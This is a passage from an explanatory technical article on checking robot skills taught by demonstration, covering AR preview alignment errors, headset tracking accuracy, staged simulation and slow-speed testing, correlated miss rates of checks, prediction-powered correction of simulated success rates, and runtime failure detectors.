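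These predictions also depend on which objects the software has detected on the table. In *What You See Is (not) What You Get*, Wozniak, Stower and colleagues (2023) built a virtual-reality scene from the robot's object detections. If the robot fails to detect a clamp, the planner ignores it and the virtual scene omits it, so the preview looks fine. Users therefore have to add any missing objects before they check the motion. AR has an advantage here because the real clamp stays in view. But a simulated policy would still be reacting to a table without the clamp, and might behave differently once the real clamp appeared in its camera images.

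For a policy, it may be better for the preview to show a limit than a path. If the controller stops the arm at the walls of a box, the headset can show that box above the real table. The box stays valid whatever the policy does next, provided that the controller checks the whole arm and leaves it room to brake. The box can keep the elbow away from the clamp, but it can't ensure that the arm pours into the bowl.

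### Errors of alignment

A preview can show the right motion in the wrong place, so an operator can judge the preview correctly and still be wrong about where the robot will move. Small angular errors matter most because their effect grows with distance. A rotation error of θ radians shifts a point at distance L by about Lθ. One degree is 0.0175 radians, so it shifts a point one metre away by about 17 mm. If the planned clearance is 20 mm, that leaves about 3 mm for all other errors combined.

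The virtual arm can line up almost perfectly with the real one at the base and still be nearly 2 cm off at the fingertips. A teacher can check the alignment better by stretching the arm out and comparing the two grippers rather than the bases.

Puljiz measured the combined error on a first-generation HoloLens. After the software aligned the headset with the robot, a user placed a virtual cube at the corner of a real table whose position was recorded in the robot's model. Over 16 tests, the cube's position in the robot's coordinates was off by 36.7 mm on average. The error exceeded 20 mm in 15 tests and reached 59 mm in the worst.

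Part of the 36.7 mm error came from the user's hand and from the hologram's instability. Puljiz subtracts 7.7 mm for the hand and 5.8 mm for the hologram, which leaves about 23 mm for the alignment, and attributes most of that to the headset losing track of its own position. But subtraction is right only if all the errors point in the same direction. If they are independent, their squares add up, and the alignment error is √(36.7² − 7.7² − 5.8²), or about 35 mm. Either figure is larger than a 20 mm clearance.

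The software's fit error can be small even when it has misplaced its model of the robot. When the software matched this model to the headset's map of the room, the points typically agreed to within 4 or 5 mm. In two of the test scenes, Puljiz inspected the match and found it plainly wrong, but the fit error was still only about 5 mm when matching started from the user's rough placement.

Newer headsets track their position better. In *XR Reality Check*, Hu, Du and colleagues (2025) compared five devices against a motion-capture system accurate to less than half a millimetre. The wearer turned in place, moved from side to side, walked in a semicircle around a target or walked back and forth, at two speeds and with plain or patterned walls.

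| Device | Average error over the whole path | Average error over 10 cm of movement |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Vision Pro | 3.62 cm | 0.52 cm |
| Meta Quest 3 | 4.52 cm | 0.77 cm |
| Magic Leap 2 | 6.11 cm | 0.93 cm |
| XReal Air 2 Ultra | 8.44 cm | 1.29 cm |
| HoloLens 2 | 9.11 cm | 1.43 cm |

These are errors in the device's estimate of its own position, not in where a hologram appears. Some of the movements were much faster than inspecting a preview requires, so a teacher who aligns the virtual arm and then moves slowly around one table would probably see smaller errors. The figures for 10 cm of movement may be a better guide for a teacher leaning over to look behind the clamp. Even so, an error of 5 to 14 mm takes up 25% to 70% of a 20 mm clearance.

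When the sideways movement sped up, the HoloLens 2's average error rose from 9.8 to 16.1 cm. Hu and colleagues found that the headset lagged behind fast movements. Plain walls doubled the XReal glasses' error during fast walking around a target, from 9.1 to 18.2 cm, but barely changed the Vision Pro's. A teacher can avoid much of this error by moving slowly, standing still when she judges a gap, and working in a room with plenty of visible detail.

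Better markers also help with alignment. *A Review of 10 Years of ProtoSpace* (2025), about an AR system for viewing spacecraft designs, describes aligning headsets with four printed tags. The software uses up to 20 points, the four corners and the centre of each tag, so it can still work if something hides one of them. Users can then make small corrections, and a game controller worked better for this than hand gestures.

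The spacing of the points matters as much as their number. If the camera misplaces one point by 1 mm relative to another 10 cm away, the angle is off by about 0.6 degrees, which shifts the virtual arm by 10 mm at a distance of one metre. If the points are a metre apart, the same error shifts the arm by only 1 mm at that distance. Even a good initial alignment can drift later. Puljiz planned to realign the headset continuously while the robot moved, but could not synchronise the HoloLens's cameras well enough.

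Much better figures exist for surgery. *AR Surgical Navigation with Surface Tracing* (2025) cites a reported accuracy of 0.78 mm for tracking a tool with the HoloLens 2's infrared sensor, but criticizes the original work for not describing how its researchers measured it. They also did not measure the angular error of the reference marker, which causes larger position errors at greater distances. The figure is for tracking a tool close to the headset, so it does not show how accurately a virtual elbow will appear across a table.

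The safest course is to measure the error on the spot and allow for it. While the real arm is still, the teacher can display the virtual arm in the same pose and measure the offset between the two at several places. If the largest offset is 15 mm, the software can draw the virtual arm 15 mm thicker on every side. This may cause some false collision alarms, but it makes any visible clearance much more likely to be real. The teacher should repeat the measurement after walking around and again before taking the headset off, in case the alignment has drifted.

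### Changes after approval

A preview shows the workspace as it was when the operator looked. ARC-LfD makes it quicker to repair a skill after something has changed, but somebody still has to notice that the skill needs repairing.

The risk grows over time, like the chance of seeing a rare fault. Suppose there is a 1-in-50 chance each working day that somebody moves or replaces something that matters to the skill. After 30 working days, the chance that this has happened at least once is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

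A stored path gives software a simple way to watch for such changes, because it determines the whole volume that the arm will sweep through. A camera can record that volume when the teacher approves the skill, and the software can check before each run whether anything new has entered it. The software can detect an object in the elbow's way without recognising it as a clamp. It also has to check that the cup and the bowl are where the skill needs them to be, because looking for new objects in the arm's path won't reveal that the bowl is missing.

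The smallest change a preview can reveal depends on the sensor. Puljiz compared the first HoloLens's map of a robot hall with a laser scan accurate to 1 mm. In the best version, half the points were within about 2.2 cm of the scan, but a quarter were more than 3.7 cm away. Such a map would reveal a toolbox on the table but could easily miss a clamp that is 1 cm taller. The map also goes out of date, because Puljiz's method assumes a static scene and does not update the map once the user has finished making it. A fixed camera that compares two pictures from the same viewpoint might notice smaller changes.

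A camera cannot detect that the rubber on the gripper's fingers has worn smooth or that the liquid is heavier than before. The skill can also change. ARC-LfD rebuilds its keyframes after every edit, and retraining changes a policy. A teacher's approval should therefore name the exact version of the skill, the object and the gripper it covers, and it should expire when any of these changes.

She could also approve every run just before it starts, as in the system that Rosen and colleagues built. A colleague would then have only seconds to move the bowl between the preview and the run. But if each preview takes 12 seconds and the robot pours 200 times a day, she would spend 40 minutes a day watching previews, most of them showing the same correct motion.

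## How can the checks be combined before a skill runs at full speed?

Before a skill first runs at full speed, the teacher can catch more faults with less effort by putting it through several different checks once each than by previewing every pour. Previewing every pour takes time and would not show her a weak grip. It makes sense to start with the checks that take little effort and cannot break anything.

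### From written rules to a full cup

She starts by writing down every requirement that software can test. For example, the cup must not tilt more than 10 degrees before it reaches the bowl, no part of the arm may come within 3 cm of the clamp, and the cup must never pass over the laptop. Software can test a stored trajectory against these rules in seconds if it has the positions of the clamp and the laptop. If a keyframe skill breaks a rule, she may be able to repair it by adding a constraint, as in ARC-LfD. Otherwise she has to demonstrate the skill again. If the skill is a policy, she can apply the rules only to simulated runs.

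The next stage is to run the skill in simulation with the bowl, the cup and the arm in many starting positions. *JoyAI-Sim* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that screens policies this way before selected trials on a real two-armed robot that tidies desks and living rooms. The software repeats a task from the same starting state and changes one thing at a time, such as an object's position or shape, the lighting, or the wording of the instruction. For each run, it records whether the grasp held, how far each object finished from its target and whether anything collided.

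Recording the conditions of each simulated run helps explain failures. If the cup skill succeeds in 48 of 50 runs with the bowl in its usual place but only 3 of 50 with the bowl elsewhere, the teacher needs to demonstrate with the bowl in new places. If the skill fails only under one lighting setting, she should first compare the rendered image with a real one.

When Liu and colleagues replayed the commands from 100 real desk-tidying runs in their simulated twin, the objects ended up in the same target locations about 90% of the time. Across versions of their policies, simulated and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.89. The twin completed 128 runs an hour with 64 copies of the scene running at once, compared with 40 an hour on the real setup. These figures come from the developers and their own scenes, and replaying commands doesn't test how a policy reacts to simulated images.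 Liu and colleagues still treat real trials as the final measure.

If the skill passes in simulation, the teacher previews it in the real workspace, where she can notice objects the simulation left out and judge whether the motion is what she meant. If the virtual arm pours into the wrong bowl, she reteaches the skill. If the virtual elbow seems to graze the clamp, she should measure the gap before reteaching the skill, because the display may be misaligned.

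Then the real arm moves for the first time, slowly and without liquid. Paliwal and colleagues use a similar procedure for motions they extract from video. They replay each motion in a digital twin of their two arms, look for problems such as the robot hitting itself or the table, and then run it on the real arms at roughly half speed. They selected ten motions for the real robot, including pouring, whisking and hammering, but give no success rate for these runs. Their work therefore shows that the procedure is practical, but not how many faults it catches.

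For this run, the teacher could put a sealed 300-gram bag of rice in the cup, which loads the fingers as much as the water would but won't spill if the cup falls. The run also includes the lag and sag of the real motors. If the arm strays from the previewed path or touches anything, she has to find out why before going on. A firmer grip may be enough to fix a dropped cup, but a wrong path usually requires a new constraint or demonstration.

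The slow runs with liquid should use plain water, even if the skill will later pour acid. They show whether the water stays in the cup and lands in the bowl, but they are gentler than full-speed runs. If the arm follows the same path at a fraction k of full speed, every velocity is multiplied by k and every acceleration by k², so at half speed the accelerations are a quarter as large.

Suppose the full-speed motion accelerates the 400-gram cup upwards at 2 metres per second squared. The fingers then have to hold 4.7 newtons, compared with 4.1 newtons at half speed. A grip that can hold 4.4 newtons would keep hold of the cup at half speed but drop it at full speed. Speed also affects spilling. In the earlier example, sideways acceleration slopes the water by 12 degrees at full speed, but the slope would be only 3 degrees at half speed. If the cup is also tilted by 20 degrees, the total is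 23 degrees at half speed, which is within the cup's 27-degree limit, and 32 degrees at full speed, which makes it spill.

She therefore has to raise the speed in steps, perhaps to 50%, 75% and 100%, and repeat the run at each. Even after 20 clean runs at one speed, the failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Slow runs are weaker evidence for a policy, because its camera images change more slowly and the arm lags less, so it may choose different actions than it would at full speed.

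Reteaching produces a new skill, which has to go through the checks again, starting with the written rules. The automatic tests are quick to repeat, but the real runs are not, so finding faults early saves time.

### Why the miss rates do not multiply

The miss rates of two checks can be multiplied to get their combined miss rate only if the misses are independent, meaning that the simulation is just as likely to catch a fault the operator overlooked in the preview as any other fault. Suppose the preview misses 24% of faults, as in the earlier calculation from Rosen's experiment, and the simulation misses 30%, an invented figure. With independent misses, the two checks together would miss 0.24 × 0.30, or 7.2%, of faults.

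A shared error breaks this assumption. Suppose the teacher measures a table marker's position relative to the robot's base and is off by 3 cm. The twin uses this measurement to place the clamp, and the headset uses it to place the virtual arm. Both show the elbow clearing the clamp by 2 cm, but the real elbow would hit it. If errors like this cause all the preview's misses, the simulation may miss the same faults. The two checks together would then miss 24%, which is the maximum because the preview alone catches the other 76%.

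For anything in between, the share that both checks miss is

P = ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)],

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With ρ = 0 this gives 7.2%, and with ρ = 0.3 it gives about 13%.

Misses can also coincide without a shared measurement, because some faults are hard for both checks to detect. Suppose a fifth of all faults are slipping grips. The preview misses all of these and 5% of the other faults, which makes 24% overall. The simulation misses 90% of the slips and 15% of the others, which makes 30%. Even if nothing else connects the two checks, together they miss

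0.2 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.186,

or 18.6%. So out of every 100 faults, 24 get past the preview, and the simulation then misses about 19 of those instead of 7.

Another preview would hardly help here, but testing the grip with a luggage scale would catch most of the slips. Checks with opposite strengths can catch even more faults than independent ones. If the simulation caught every fault that the preview missed, no fault would get past both.

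Paliwal and colleagues manually align each motion's starting position and direction with the robot's workspace in simulation. A preview could easily use the same alignment, and both checks would then share any mistake in it. Their method also reconstructs only the hand and the object, so it can't account for obstacles in the original scene.

The teacher can make the checks less dependent on each other by measuring the same thing in another way. For example, she can guide the real fingertip to the clamp and compare the position calculated from the joint angles with the clamp's position in the twin. She could also make faulty versions of the skill, with a lower elbow, a shifted pouring point or a looser grip. Counting how many pass both checks would help her estimate how many faults both miss, but only for the kinds of fault she has thought of.

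Adding stages also increases false rejections. If five stages each reject 10% of sound skills, and their errors are independent, only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of sound skills pass them all. After a rejection, the person teaching the robot should therefore take a quick measurement to check whether the fault is real, and reteach the skill only if it is.

### Correcting simulated scores with a few real trials

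The teacher may also want to know how often the skill will succeed. Simulations often overestimate this, but she can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount, because even the same simulator may overestimate or underestimate success. Xu and colleagues found that the video model Ctrl-World predicted success too often, whereas *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says it underestimates success because of errors in contact and motion.

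Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, measure the simulator's error with a small number of real trials. They use prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines many cheap predictions with a few true measurements. In its simplest form, the estimated success rate is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ Sⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − Sᵢ).

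The first term is the average score S over N simulated runs. The second is the average difference between the real score Y and the simulated score over n other layouts that the robot has tried both in simulation and in reality.

Suppose the teacher simulates 200 random bowl positions and the skill succeeds in 170, or 85%. She then tests another 20 positions both in simulation and on the real robot. The skill succeeds in 18 of them in simulation and in 14 of those 18 on the real robot. The real success rate is therefore (18 − 14)/20, or 20 percentage points, below the simulated one, so the corrected estimate is 85% − 20% = 65%. The real trials alone would give 70%, but these 20 positions seem to have been slightly easier than average, since the simulated success rate was 90% on them and 85% on the first 200.

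The standard error of the corrected estimate is

√[Var(Y − S)/n + Var(S)/N] = √(0.168/20 + 0.128/200),

or about 9.5 percentage points. With the 20 real trials alone it would be 10.5 points. The simulated runs are therefore worth about four extra real trials. Even an unlimited number would be worth only about six, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 20 differences.

Badithela and colleagues also found a modest gain on a real arm. They trained a policy to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 objects tested both on the arm and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, the 90% confidence interval averaged 0.16 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.187 for real trials alone. Across this policy and a second, more general one, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20% to 25%.

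The gain depends on how well the simulation predicts individual outcomes. The correlation between paired scores was 0.72 for the tomato policy and 0.59 for the general one. When the researchers left out the general policy's hardest starting position, its correlation fell to about −0.05, and simulation no longer helped. The simple formula helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores, Y − S, has a smaller variance than the real score, Y. If real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5. Hickok's 225 paired runs, pooled across the five systems, have a correlation of about 0.46, so the formula would have made the estimate slightly less precise.

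To raise the correlation, Badithela and colleagues gave the policy the same random seed in both settings. For each real starting position, they also averaged 20 simulated runs with starting positions spread over a 2 cm square. The teacher could do both. She also has to choose the positions for her real trials at random from all those the skill should handle, since testing only easy positions would bias the result.

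A corrected average still doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. A 95% success rate may be fine if the arm stops in the other 5% of cases, but not if it spills acid.

### Monitoring at full speed

A runtime failure detector monitors the skill as it runs and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. *Physical AI* separates this from assessing a policy beforehand, because a detector guides interventions during the run.

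Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a detector that learns only from successes:

1. A network trains on successful demonstrations. From four recent camera images and the next four commanded actions, it learns what the camera should see afterwards.
2. During a run, the software takes the image that the camera actually recorded and runs the network backwards to find the random noise ε that would have produced it. The score is r = ‖ε/σ‖², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in training. An image that doesn't fit the preceding images and actions tends to get a high score.
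3. To set the alarm threshold, the software records the highest score in each of N successful runs by the policy and sorts these peaks from low to high. The threshold is the peak in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept and the brackets mean rounding up.

With 19 successful runs and an α of 10%, the threshold is the 18th-lowest peak. If later successful runs resemble these 19, at most 10% of them will trigger an alarm. The teacher needs more runs to get the rate below 5%. She never has to produce a failure, which is a big advantage if a failure means spilled acid, but she does need successful runs at full speed, because half-speed runs give the detector different inputs.

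Huang and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks based on surgery, two simulated and two on a real surgical robot. With the wrist camera, it detected 95.6% of failures and raised false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs. When they trained the network four times from different random starting points, it detected 93.4% of failures on average, with false alarms in 4.7% of successful runs. The researchers caused 230 of the 320 failures themselves, for example by forcing the gripper open, so the detection rate could differ for the failures that a cup skill produces.

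A robot that pours 200 cups a week and fails 2% of the time would have four failures a week. At the better pair of rates, the detector would catch nearly all of them but also raise about five false alarms, so more than half of all alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the arm, but pausing mid-pour can cause a spill.

When the detector did catch a failure, the alarm also came late, an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began. An arm moving at 250 millimetres per second travels about 245 millimetres in that time, so the elbow would probably have hit the clamp already. A check before the run has to catch that kind of fault. The detector is more useful for problems that nobody could have seen during the check, such as a cup that has since become wet and is starting to slip.

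Detectors are less reliable when conditions change. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE, a detector that estimates the risk of failure from a policy's internal activations. They set its threshold using runs in familiar conditions, then tested it with new objects and tasks, clutter and different lighting. They report

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of failures detected, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of failures missed. On a real robot running the policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, which implies that about 58% of the runs failed.

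Rajaprakash and colleagues then added runs with altered scenes and reworded instructions to the detector's training and calibration data. The score rose to 0.54, still worse than a constant alarm. With another policy, π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for a constant alarm. These are averages over nine threshold settings, and a well-chosen setting could do better. A teacher who changes the lighting or the cup should still assume that the detector needs recalibrating too.

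World models can also detect failures. Xu and colleagues tested one at the three-quarter point of each run, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Retraining with failed motions raised the share of failures it detected from 53% to 70%. But the test runs were also in the training data, so these figures don't show how well it would do on new runs.

Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm. In Recova, which Liu and colleagues developed partly in a digital twin, a vision-language model monitors the real robot. If the task has stalled but nothing is out of place, a person demonstrates the task again. If something has fallen or become stuck, the robot tries a recovery skill learned for that problem, and the model compares the scene with the original images before the task restarts. If the recovery fails or the robot has no suitable skill, a person demonstrates one, and the demonstration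 becomes training data. On one task, the share of attempts that needed human help fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds.

The same model detects problems and checks whether the recovery has fixed them. If it can't detect a film of water on the table, it may miss the spill both times, just as two earlier checks can share a mistake. A simpler, separate sensor would help. For example, the gripper's position sensor can show that the gap between the fingers is narrower than the cup, which means the gripper is no longer holding it.

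### Retesting after a change

An approved skill doesn't always have to start again from the beginning when something changes. For the cup skill, the teacher could reasonably use these rules:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New demonstrations or retraining | All of them |
| Taller clamp or different table layout | All except the grip test |
| New type of cup | Simulation, preview, grip test, and slow and full-speed runs |
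| Worn or replaced gripper pads | Grip test, and slow and full-speed runs |
| New lighting, for a camera-driven policy | Simulation, slow and full-speed runs, and detector calibration |

Software can do some of this retesting automatically. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin that a depth camera keeps up to date. The robot arm has to reach a cube without hitting a box. Before each real run, a virtual arm performs the task in the twin, which takes one or two seconds. If it reaches the cube safely, the software sends the same joint commands to the real arm. If it fails, an operator demonstrates the task in virtual reality, the policy trains further in the twin, and the new version has to pass the same test.

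This also avoids the difficulty of previewing a policy, because the real arm repeats a motion that the virtual arm has already completed. But the policy can't react to anything that changes during the run.

A policy can fail completely after one change to the scene. Sun and colleagues altered the simulated scene by adding a pillar, replacing the obstacle with a tall box, or moving the target. In every altered scene, seven policies trained for earlier scenes each failed all 100 attempts.

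Repairing the policy was much less dependable than detecting that it no longer worked. After retraining with complete demonstrations, the study's own method averaged 83% success with the pillar, 67% with the moved target and only 17% with the tall box. An existing method used for comparison reached 100% with the box. In timing tests, each retraining run took about two hours, with four runs sharing a graphics card. In a separate session, an operator needed 230 attempts over 35 minutes to record ten acceptable demonstrations.

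The twin can only test for changes that the camera captures and the software represents. Its position calculation assumes that every object rests directly on the table, so a clamp on top of a block could appear in the wrong place. The scene also has to stay still between the simulated run and the real one. If a colleague reaches across the table in those few seconds, the arm will carry out a motion that was safe only with the table clear. The arm therefore still needs a sensor that can stop it.
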